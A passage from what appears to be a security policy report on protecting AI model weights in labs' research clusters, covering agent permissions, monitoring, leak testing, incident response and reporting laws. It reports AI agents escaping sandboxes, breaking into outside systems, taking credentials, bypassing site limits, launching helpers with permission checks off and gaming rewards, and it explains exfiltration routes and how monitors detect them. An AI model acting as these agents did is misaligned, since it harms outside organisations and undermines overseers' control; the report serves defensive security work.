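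A model copy on an isolated government network can't receive a weekly key from the lab. The lab could instead send an officer with the necessary clearance to renew the key in person and inspect the logs, perhaps every three months. If the government refuses these visits, the lab should decide before delivering the copy whether it would accept never getting it back.

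## Limiting what AI agents can reach in research clusters

Many of the users inside a lab's clusters are now AI agents, which are models that work on a task by themselves, running commands and reacting to the results. Agents write research code, launch training runs and save checkpoints, so they need accounts, and each account is another possible route to the weights. By spring 2026, Anthropic had concluded that its internal use of agents had outgrown traditional ways of controlling and monitoring access.

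Agents can also create copies faster than people can review them. Suppose each of the 40 fine-tuning projects in the earlier example leaves one agent running overnight. If each agent launches 20 short runs and saves five checkpoints from each, the lab has 4,000 new copies by morning, compared with 340 models in its registry. Reviewing each copy for five minutes would take 333 hours. If the copies were full models at 2 TB each, the lab would probably run out of disk space first, but 4,000 one-gigabyte adapters would take up only 4 TB, too little for anyone to notice.

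An agent can misuse its access even if nobody wants to steal anything. OpenAI describes an agent that had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It obtained and copied the original, and the training process rewarded it. An agent told to train a small model that matches a large one might similarly copy the large one's weights. Outsiders can also redirect an agent by putting hostile text in a dataset it reads. Thiergart and colleagues warn that such an attack on a model doing research could lead to the theft of a lab's most sensitive weights.

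### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could find and exploit software flaws. It ran the test without the usual safeguards against hacking so that the results would reflect the models' full ability. A sandbox was supposed to keep the agents off the internet. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype that only a few employees used.

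The agents escaped the sandbox and broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July to look for answers to the test. They ran commands on 41 of the server processes behind its dataset service, obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributes the attack to an autonomous AI agent system and reports no evidence of tampering with public models. OpenAI linked the attack to its own agents four days later.

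Neither company has reported that the agents took model weights. That is only partly reassuring, because on 19 July agents running another unreleased OpenAI model gained administrator control of a research cluster and credentials for the service that stores the company's secrets. The agents had been trying to solve their test, and weights may not have helped with that.

As with the leaks at Microsoft, xAI and Google, there had been earlier warnings. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July OpenAI found that agents had taken over an internal software service. It rebuilt the service, and hacking tests resumed on 7 July, one day before the events that led to Hugging Face began. OpenAI acknowledges that some signals could have triggered an earlier response.

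OpenAI then had to find every copy of the research prototype. By 23 July, staff reported that they had shut down all work involving that family of models and locked down the weights. On 28 July, OpenAI (2026) said it had deactivated and encrypted the prototype and restricted researchers' access to it. But on 29 July the company shut down another checkpoint from the same family, which had been getting little traffic. A complete registry should have turned up that checkpoint on the first day of the search. OpenAI has since moved the family's checkpoints to restricted storage, removed the copies it could find from their original research locations and started changing the encryption keys.

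### What OpenAI changed

Besides the network changes described earlier, OpenAI tightened its sandboxes. High-risk or untrusted code written by a model now has to run in a virtual machine, a simulated computer isolated from the real one. The sandbox and the surrounding cluster have independent network controls, so a single failure shouldn't open both. The isolation rules also cover software that reads a model's output, since malicious output could compromise that software.

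High-risk workloads can no longer reach the internet directly or through another system. They can get web material only from a service that supplies cached pages. Cached pages may be enough for many coding tasks, but the restriction makes it harder to test how an agent behaves on live websites.

OpenAI also expanded its monitoring. Detectors check the model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to automated investigators. The company aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of the system flagging a concern. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes of receiving one of the most serious alerts that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the work. The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it covers.

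In an hour, an agent can copy 450 GB of weights over a one-gigabit-per-second connection, nearly all of the half-terabyte model in the earlier examples. At 10 megabits per second, it can copy only 4.5 GB, though that is still enough for four adapters. Monitoring therefore works best alongside an egress limit and an automatic cut-off.

OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The estimate is plausible, but OpenAI made it after studying this incident, so it is weaker evidence of how the monitoring would perform in the next one.

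The changes delayed training, though the attack was not the only reason. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) quotes the company as saying the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". OpenAI had also found that Astra, an unreleased model not involved in the attack, might have reached the company's "Critical" threshold for hacking ability. According to Fortune, this was the first time OpenAI had paused AI development over safety concerns.

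Anthropic also paused some work that summer after finding that Claude models had broken into outside systems during tests. The table gives each company's latest reported status.

| Company | What it paused | Status |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Frontier model runs in research clusters that could execute code or reach the internet | Partly resumed by 18 August, one workload at a time |
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Ended after two weeks |
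| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Still on hold on 18 August |
| OpenAI | Astra workloads that didn't meet the new security rules | Many still paused on 18 August |
| Anthropic | Hacking tests of unreleased models, internal and external | Resumed by 31 August |
| Anthropic | Higher-risk reinforcement learning on unreleased models | Mostly resumed by 31 August; some still paused |

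OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so at least some of the Astra work must have restarted. The release doesn't show whether the largest run restarted too.

### Claude on real websites

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes less serious behaviour during tests and everyday work inside the company. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, and submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. It also bypassed restrictions on paid or protected data and limits on its own web-fetching tool.

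Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House. It said the cases it had found so far had minimal real-world impact, and none of the four kinds of behaviour involved stealing model weights.

*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic has suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations. Some of the behaviour described in the article occurred in ordinary internal use, which the suspension doesn't cover, so agents doing everyday work still need their own limits.

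AI agents do too much work for people to review afterward, so the lab has to restrict what agents can do in the first place. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a search for earlier incidents that began with a scan of about 141,000 transcripts, which missed a break-in from January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts. Software flagged 9.2 million of them, which Claude reviewed, and the search found no further cases as serious as the four already known. At one minute per flagged transcript, a person working 2,000 hours a year would have needed about 77 years to do that review.

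### What an agent's account should allow

The simplest way to give an agent access is to run it under a researcher's account, which is also the most dangerous. The agent can then do everything the researcher can, and the read log can't show which of them opened a file. It is safer to give each agent its own identity, with only the permissions its task requires and never more than its owner has. These are possible settings for one researcher and an agent she uses to test training data:

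| Action | The researcher | Her agent |
|---|---|---|
| Querying models | Her project's seven models | The one model its task names |
| Training | Approved programs | Approved programs, up to 20 runs |
| Opening weight files directly | With a second person's approval | Never |
| Keeping new checkpoints | As the project needs | Ten at a time, for up to 14 days |
| Deleting checkpoints | Her project's | Only those from its own runs |
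| Changing permissions or network rules | With a second person's approval | Never |
| Length of access | 90 days | Until the task ends |

Giving each agent a **separate identity** lets operators cut off one agent without stopping the others. Before July, many of OpenAI's research workloads used the same credential for the internal software service, and OpenAI removed it from new workloads after the first break-in. Agents also passed credentials to one another, so a credential should work only from the sandbox it was issued to. If an agent starts helper agents, each helper needs its own identity, with no more access than the agent that started it.

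An agent has little reason to open weight files, even those of the model it runs on, because a serving system handles them. Like researchers, it can do most of its work with query access and approved training programs. These limits become restrictive when its task is to improve the training program itself. It can test its changes on a small public model or a stand-in, but a person should review the new code before it runs on protected weights.

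A limit on new copies should count files as well as bytes, because adapters use so little space. With a limit of ten checkpoints per agent, the 40 overnight projects would leave at most 400 copies instead of 4,000. Long training runs need frequent saves, so the storage system can replace older saves automatically and count only those the agent keeps.

Agents should not be able to delete anyone else's checkpoints. In February, Anthropic undid three days of training on its Mythos Preview model after seeing signs that the model was gaming its rewards. The company could do this because it still had a checkpoint from before the problem started. An agent with broad permission to tidy up storage might have deleted that checkpoint.

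When the storage system automatically registers an agent's checkpoint, it should fill in the parent and protection level from the system's own records. If the agent filled in those fields, it could give a copy too little protection, either by mistake or because somebody had hijacked the agent. The entry should name the agent and the person responsible for it.

That owner has to be a real person who can explain what the agent is doing. If the owner leaves the project, the agent's access should end until somebody else takes over. Any security responder should be able to stop the agent without the owner's involvement, and the owner should have to justify a restart. Responders may not use that authority, though. OpenAI's responders investigated the alert on 27 June and advised that the test could continue. A lab could therefore require responders to stop any agent that probes systems outside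 its task, and to investigate afterwards.

Someone also has to maintain the permission rules. Carlucci and colleagues found no role named in labs' public documents as responsible for access policy or for pausing and restricting agents, though labs may have such people without mentioning them. If nobody has the job, agents' total access may keep growing through small exceptions that each look reasonable. Anthropic, by contrast, has reduced the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights.

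### Where the SL5 draft puts agents

The SL5 draft keeps agents' experiments outside the weight enclaves. The model that plans an experiment can run inside an enclave, but the code it writes runs elsewhere on the lab's sealed network, on a confined machine with few privileges. Thiergart and colleagues let this code, unlike programs inside the enclave, run without full human review so that automated research can move quickly.

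This is stricter than the account rules above because it adds a physical and network boundary, so a mistake in an agent's permissions would not by itself let it reach the weight files. The sealed network would also have made an attack on an outside company like Hugging Face much harder.

The boundary does less to protect the rest of the lab. Agents that escaped their confined machines could still attack other systems on the sealed network, as they did inside OpenAI. Thiergart and colleagues treat misaligned AI (models that act against their developers' intentions) as a distinct kind of insider threat. They expect many of their defences against states to help, but leave measures aimed at such models to later versions. A lab that follows the draft would therefore still need separate identities, limits on copies and named owners for its agents.

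The enclave's testing and signing rules would also slow some of the work that agents do best. At two hours per program, an agent could try at most five new training programs on a protected model in a ten-hour night. It could instead try 20 on a small unprotected model and submit the best in the morning, but it would miss improvements that appear only in large models.

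## Testing the controls and responding to a missing copy

A lab can adopt all the controls described so far without knowing whether they work. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes how an employee whose AI use nobody logged gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions led the agent to start helper agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of the helpers deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic learned about these agents only because of the damage, so it might never have discovered an agent that had quietly copied a checkpoint.

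### Four measures

A lab can track the following figures every month.

| Measure | Definition | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Unregistered share | Copies found without a registry entry, divided by all copies found | The search may miss copies |
| Expired access | Grants that still open a model after their end date, divided by all grants past their end date | The lab can set later end dates |
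| Matched reads | Logged reads that match an approved job, divided by all logged reads | Unlogged reads don't count |
| Detection time | Time from the first byte of a planted test copy leaving the network to the first alert | Real thieves may be harder to spot |

A lab can estimate how many unregistered copies it has missed by searching in two ways and comparing the results. Suppose a storage scan finds 40 unregistered copies, a search of job records finds 30, and 20 appear on both lists. The scan found 20 of the 30 copies in the job records, so it probably finds about two-thirds of all unregistered copies, which suggests a total of 60. The two searches found 50 between them, so about ten are still missing. The true number is higher if some copies, such as an encrypted archive that somebody made by hand, are hard to find by either method.

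The lab should test expired access by trying to open the model with the old grant, because a list of permissions won't reveal a session that never closed. The share of expired grants that still work should be zero. A lab could meet that target by giving everyone access for a year, so it should also report how long a typical grant lasts.

Poor logging can make the share of matched reads look better, because reads missing from the log are never checked. In the earlier example, 99.9% of a million daily reads matched an approved job, which left 1,000 to investigate. If the lab also plants harmless test reads and only 95% of them reach the log, the log is probably missing about 53,000 real reads a day. Fixing the log would then matter far more than investigating the 1,000 unmatched reads.

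To measure detection time, the lab sends out a file of random numbers with the format and size of a real model. Detection time is most useful when compared with transfer time. A half-terabyte copy takes 67 minutes on a gigabit connection, so an alert after 20 minutes leaves time to stop it, but one after two hours is too late. The lab should report missed tests separately because they have no detection time to include in the average.

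A few successful tests are only weak evidence that the controls work. A lab that catches all ten planted copies could still be missing one in four. It would need 59 tests without a miss to be 95% confident that it misses fewer than one in 20.

### The December 2026 security reviews

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security reviews had placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3 of RAND's five security levels. Reuters's summary, carried in the Jerusalem Post's *China-tied hackers use AI tool in CIA, FBI breaches*, attributes the rating to two people familiar with the matter, but Reuters could not verify the story. A lab at level 3 should withstand cybercrime syndicates and insiders, but not skilled hackers working for a state.

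Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, told the newspaper that neither was fully at level 3. Anthropic disputed how the assessments had been characterised and said that RAND had carried them out without access to the company's internal systems (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). OpenAI did not immediately respond to Reuters, and the published summaries of the story include no reply from it.

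Anthropic's objection is a fair reason to doubt the rating's details, but the rating roughly fits the company's own account. Anthropic's August report still excludes sophisticated insiders, whom level 3 should stop, and state attackers who use previously unknown flaws. *Closing the AI Security Gap* also puts frontier companies at roughly level 3. If that is right, the labs have made some progress since May 2025, when Thiergart put most of them at about level 2.

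The published accounts don't specify whether the reviews covered research systems. Reviewers without internal access could hardly have counted research copies or checked where they were. A thief can choose the least protected copy, so it seems safest to treat the rating as an upper limit on how well research copies are protected.

Rosen said that better security would mean isolating systems from outside networks, tightening supply-chain controls and restricting employees' access. Mehta (2026) notes in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* that these measures could slow the development of new models. Rosen also wants the US government to share classified threat assessments with the labs. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, went further, arguing that the government should require labs to do more.

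Key AI companies have committed to giving outside evaluators access to their operations, but as the title of a 2026 Brookings piece puts it, *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence*. A reviewer would learn little about research copies from a guided tour. It would be better to check in both directions, as auditors do in a warehouse. The reviewer picks 20 weight files at random from storage and asks for their registry entries, approved users and recent readers. Then the reviewer picks 20 registry entries and asks to see the files. The first check finds unregistered copies, and the second finds entries that are out of date.

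Preparing for a reviewer can also expose problems. While assembling material to share with METR, an outside evaluator, Anthropic found the transcripts that its first search for break-ins had missed.

### Red-team exercises

A red team attacks an organisation with its permission to find weaknesses before a real attacker does. AI labs have had several such attacks this year. In September, people in a bug-hunting programme used Claude to break into ChatGPT (Rao, 2026, *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT*). In October, red teamers got into Anthropic's Slack, its staff messaging service, through flaws in other companies' products. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #192*, called this the scariest of the recent hacks.

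An intruder who reads a lab's Slack messages can learn where models are stored and sometimes find passwords, which makes it much easier to reach the weights stored elsewhere. In 2023, a real attacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and obtained private information about its technology.

For research copies, the most useful exercise probably starts inside the network. The lab gives the red team an ordinary researcher's account and asks it to get a decoy checkpoint to an outside server. This tests what happens after someone steals a password or bribes an employee, without the team spending weeks breaking in first. The decoy should contain random numbers, because sending out real weights would create another copy to protect. Only a few people should know about the exercise in advance, including someone who can stop it.

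A successful test attack proves that a weakness exists, but a failed one is weaker evidence that the system is secure, especially if the team made little effort. A member of METR's staff spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal AI use and found several new vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic has fixed. One capable person working for a few weeks is about the effort RAND assumes at level 2, although an invited tester presumably starts with better information. At level 3, RAND assumes ten experienced professionals working for several months, and few labs are likely to pay for a test of that size more than once a year.

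### Automated leak tests

Networks change every day, so a red team's findings soon go out of date. Between exercises, a program inside each protected network can try to send a harmless file out by every route the lab can think of. These include direct uploads, code-sharing sites that the network permits, and website address lookups, which can carry small amounts of hidden data. A server outside the lab records what arrives.

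The lab should record whether the file got out and whether anyone received an alert as separate results. If the network blocks a transfer without alerting anyone, an attacker can keep trying other routes unnoticed. Testing eight routes from each of five clusters takes 40 attempts a day, which a program can handle easily. The program should reveal that an alert was a test only after the analysts have responded, or they will learn to ignore the tests.

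Isolated networks need these tests too. RAND's 2024 report includes an expert estimate of about 300 unintended communications a year from isolated classified networks. That total covers many networks, so the rate for each may be low. Still, the organisations that run classified networks have far more experience with isolating networks than any AI lab, so a lab should expect some accidental connections of its own.

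A lack of alerts is poor evidence that nothing is wrong. Xinhua's *Anthropic discloses real-world cyber evaluation incidents involving AI models* (2026) reports that Claude models entered three organisations' systems during the tests Anthropic disclosed in July, and that two of the organisations didn't know until Anthropic told them. The models had used weak passwords and services that required no login.

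For eleven months, from May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic also failed to notice that its filters for blocking biological misuse were off for all the vendors whose workers rate its models' answers. The setting that disabled the filters also stopped the company from recording what they would have flagged, so nothing in the log looked unusual. A daily planted test prompt would probably have revealed the problem within a day.

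### A helpful-only checkpoint on the wrong server

Suppose a routine scan finds a 2 TB folder of weights on an old evaluation server. The server has internet access and isn't on the list of approved storage. The weights belong to a helpful-only checkpoint at SL3, and the folder is 40 days old. The lab might respond as follows:

1. **Preserve the logs.** Staff stop the automatic deletion of logs on the server, the network and the original storage system, and copy them somewhere nobody can edit. They also save the contents of the server's memory, which switching it off would erase. This should take minutes. If data is leaving at that moment, they disconnect the server first.
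2. **Cut access.** They disconnect the server and suspend the account that made the copy. They leave the folder in place because it is evidence. If they find a key or password beside the weights, they replace it immediately.
3. **Identify the copy and its relatives.** The hash leads to the registry entry, which names the parent model and any fine-tunes, adapters or compressed versions. Whoever copied one model may have copied others, so staff search every system for the whole family, not just for the exact hash.
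4. **Establish who read it.** The read log for the original file should identify who copied it to the server. The server's own records, if it kept any, show who opened the folder afterwards. Network records show how much data left.
5. **Replace credentials.** Staff replace every password, token and key that the server held or that anyone used on it, working from a clean machine so that an intruder can't capture the new ones. If the model's encryption key was within reach, they encrypt the remaining copies again under a new key.
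6. **Judge the harm.** Someone outside the project decides whether a theft is ruled out, possible or confirmed, and what a thief could do with the model.
7. **Notify.** The lab tells its leadership and safety team, any partner whose systems or data are involved, and the authorities.

The fourth step often decides the case. Suppose the server sent 900 GB to the internet in those 40 days, and staff can account for 700 GB of it. The remaining 200 GB is too little for even a 4-bit copy of the model, which is 500 GB, so a complete theft by that route is unlikely. But if the network records cover only the last 30 days, someone could easily have sent out a 4-bit copy during the first ten. When records are missing like this, the lab should treat the model as possibly stolen.

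The third step is the easiest to finish too early, as OpenAI found with its research prototype. Anthropic's first search for break-ins was incomplete partly because the company wanted to disclose them quickly. A lab can reasonably announce early results, as long as it says they are incomplete and keeps searching.

The order of the list is flexible after the first two steps, and several people can work in parallel. Notification can't wait for a complete investigation. Some legal deadlines start when the company becomes aware of an incident, so the company should involve a lawyer on the first day.

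### Why nobody can revoke stolen weights

A stolen password is useful only while a server accepts it. Once the owner changes the password, every copy of the old one becomes useless.

A thief can load stolen weights onto his own machines and run the model without authorization from any server, even if the lab has closed his account, replaced its keys or withdrawn the model from sale. He can make more copies for almost nothing. The lab can't send him a safety update, and he has no reason to install one. Even if the police seize his computers, they can't show that no other copy exists.

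A thief can't use encrypted files without the key, so investigators need to know whether the server held the weights in readable form. A helpful-only checkpoint in an ordinary folder was probably readable.

After a confirmed theft, the lab can do little except limit the consequences. If the model is good at finding software flaws, the lab can use its own copy to look for flaws in widely used programs and warn their maintainers. If the danger is biological, the lab can tell the government what the model can and can't help with. It can also ask websites to remove the files, which may keep casual users away but won't stop anyone who has already downloaded them. All these measures work better when started early, which is the main argument for reporting a theft before it has hurt anyone.

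### Which laws require a report

California's SB 53 requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their theft, counts only if it "results in death or bodily injury", so developers don't have to report a stolen research copy on that ground if it has harmed nobody. A 24-hour deadline applies when a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

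The law also requires a developer to report a model that deceives it to get around its controls or monitoring, if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. No one has to be injured. A developer might therefore have to report an AI agent that used deception to get a copy of the weights, but would not have to report a human spy who took the same file. The requirement excludes behaviour in a test designed to produce it, so there could be disputes over whether it covers cases like the Hugging Face attack, where the agents were taking a hacking test.

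The EU AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents "without undue delay". Its definition of a serious incident lists results such as death, serious damage to health or property, and disruption of critical infrastructure, so theft alone doesn't obviously qualify. The Code of Practice fills much of this gap for the companies that have signed it, because it lists the exfiltration of model weights as a serious cybersecurity breach and sets a five-day deadline for the first report. A lab could still argue that the loss of a minor checkpoint isn't serious, but that argument would be hard to make for a helpful-only version of a frontier model.

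New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so it imposes no reporting duty yet. The version the legislature passed in 2025 covered theft of weights if the theft was demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, and theft of a helpful-only model might well have met that test. Amendments in 2026 brought the Act close to California's law, and it too now appears to count theft as an incident only if it causes injury. Its reporting deadline of 72 hours is still shorter than California's.

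| Rule | Deadline for the first report | Theft of a research copy, no harm so far |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | 15 days | Not covered, unless a model's own deception was involved |
| EU AI Act | Without undue delay | Probably not covered |
| EU Code of Practice | Five days | Covered if the breach is serious |
| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | 72 hours | Probably not covered |

Other systems for tracking AI incidents also separate harm from the risk of harm. The OECD's *Anthropic Raises AI Misalignment and Cybersecurity Risk in Latest Model Report* (2026), an automatically labelled entry in its incident monitor, classes the concerns about Model 2 as a "hazard" because no harm had occurred. This distinction is sensible for statistics but works badly as a rule for reporting stolen weights, because authorities who learn of a theft only after someone is hurt have lost the chance to prepare.

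Securities law may close part of the gap. Anthropic filed for a stock market listing in October. Under rules the US securities regulator adopted in 2023, listed companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of judging it material to investors. The theft of a lab's best unreleased model would probably be material even if nobody had been hurt. But these disclosures are meant to inform shareholders and needn't describe what the stolen model can do.

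OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* asks governments to require developers to secure the systems they control, and cites break-ins by OpenAI's own models as a reason. A duty to report stolen weights promptly would fit that proposal well. Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expect California's choices in implementing SB 53 to influence AI rules elsewhere, so California would be a good place to introduce the duty. Until the law changes, a lab can adopt its own rule of telling the authorities within five days whenever it can't rule out the theft of a research copy at SL3 or above.
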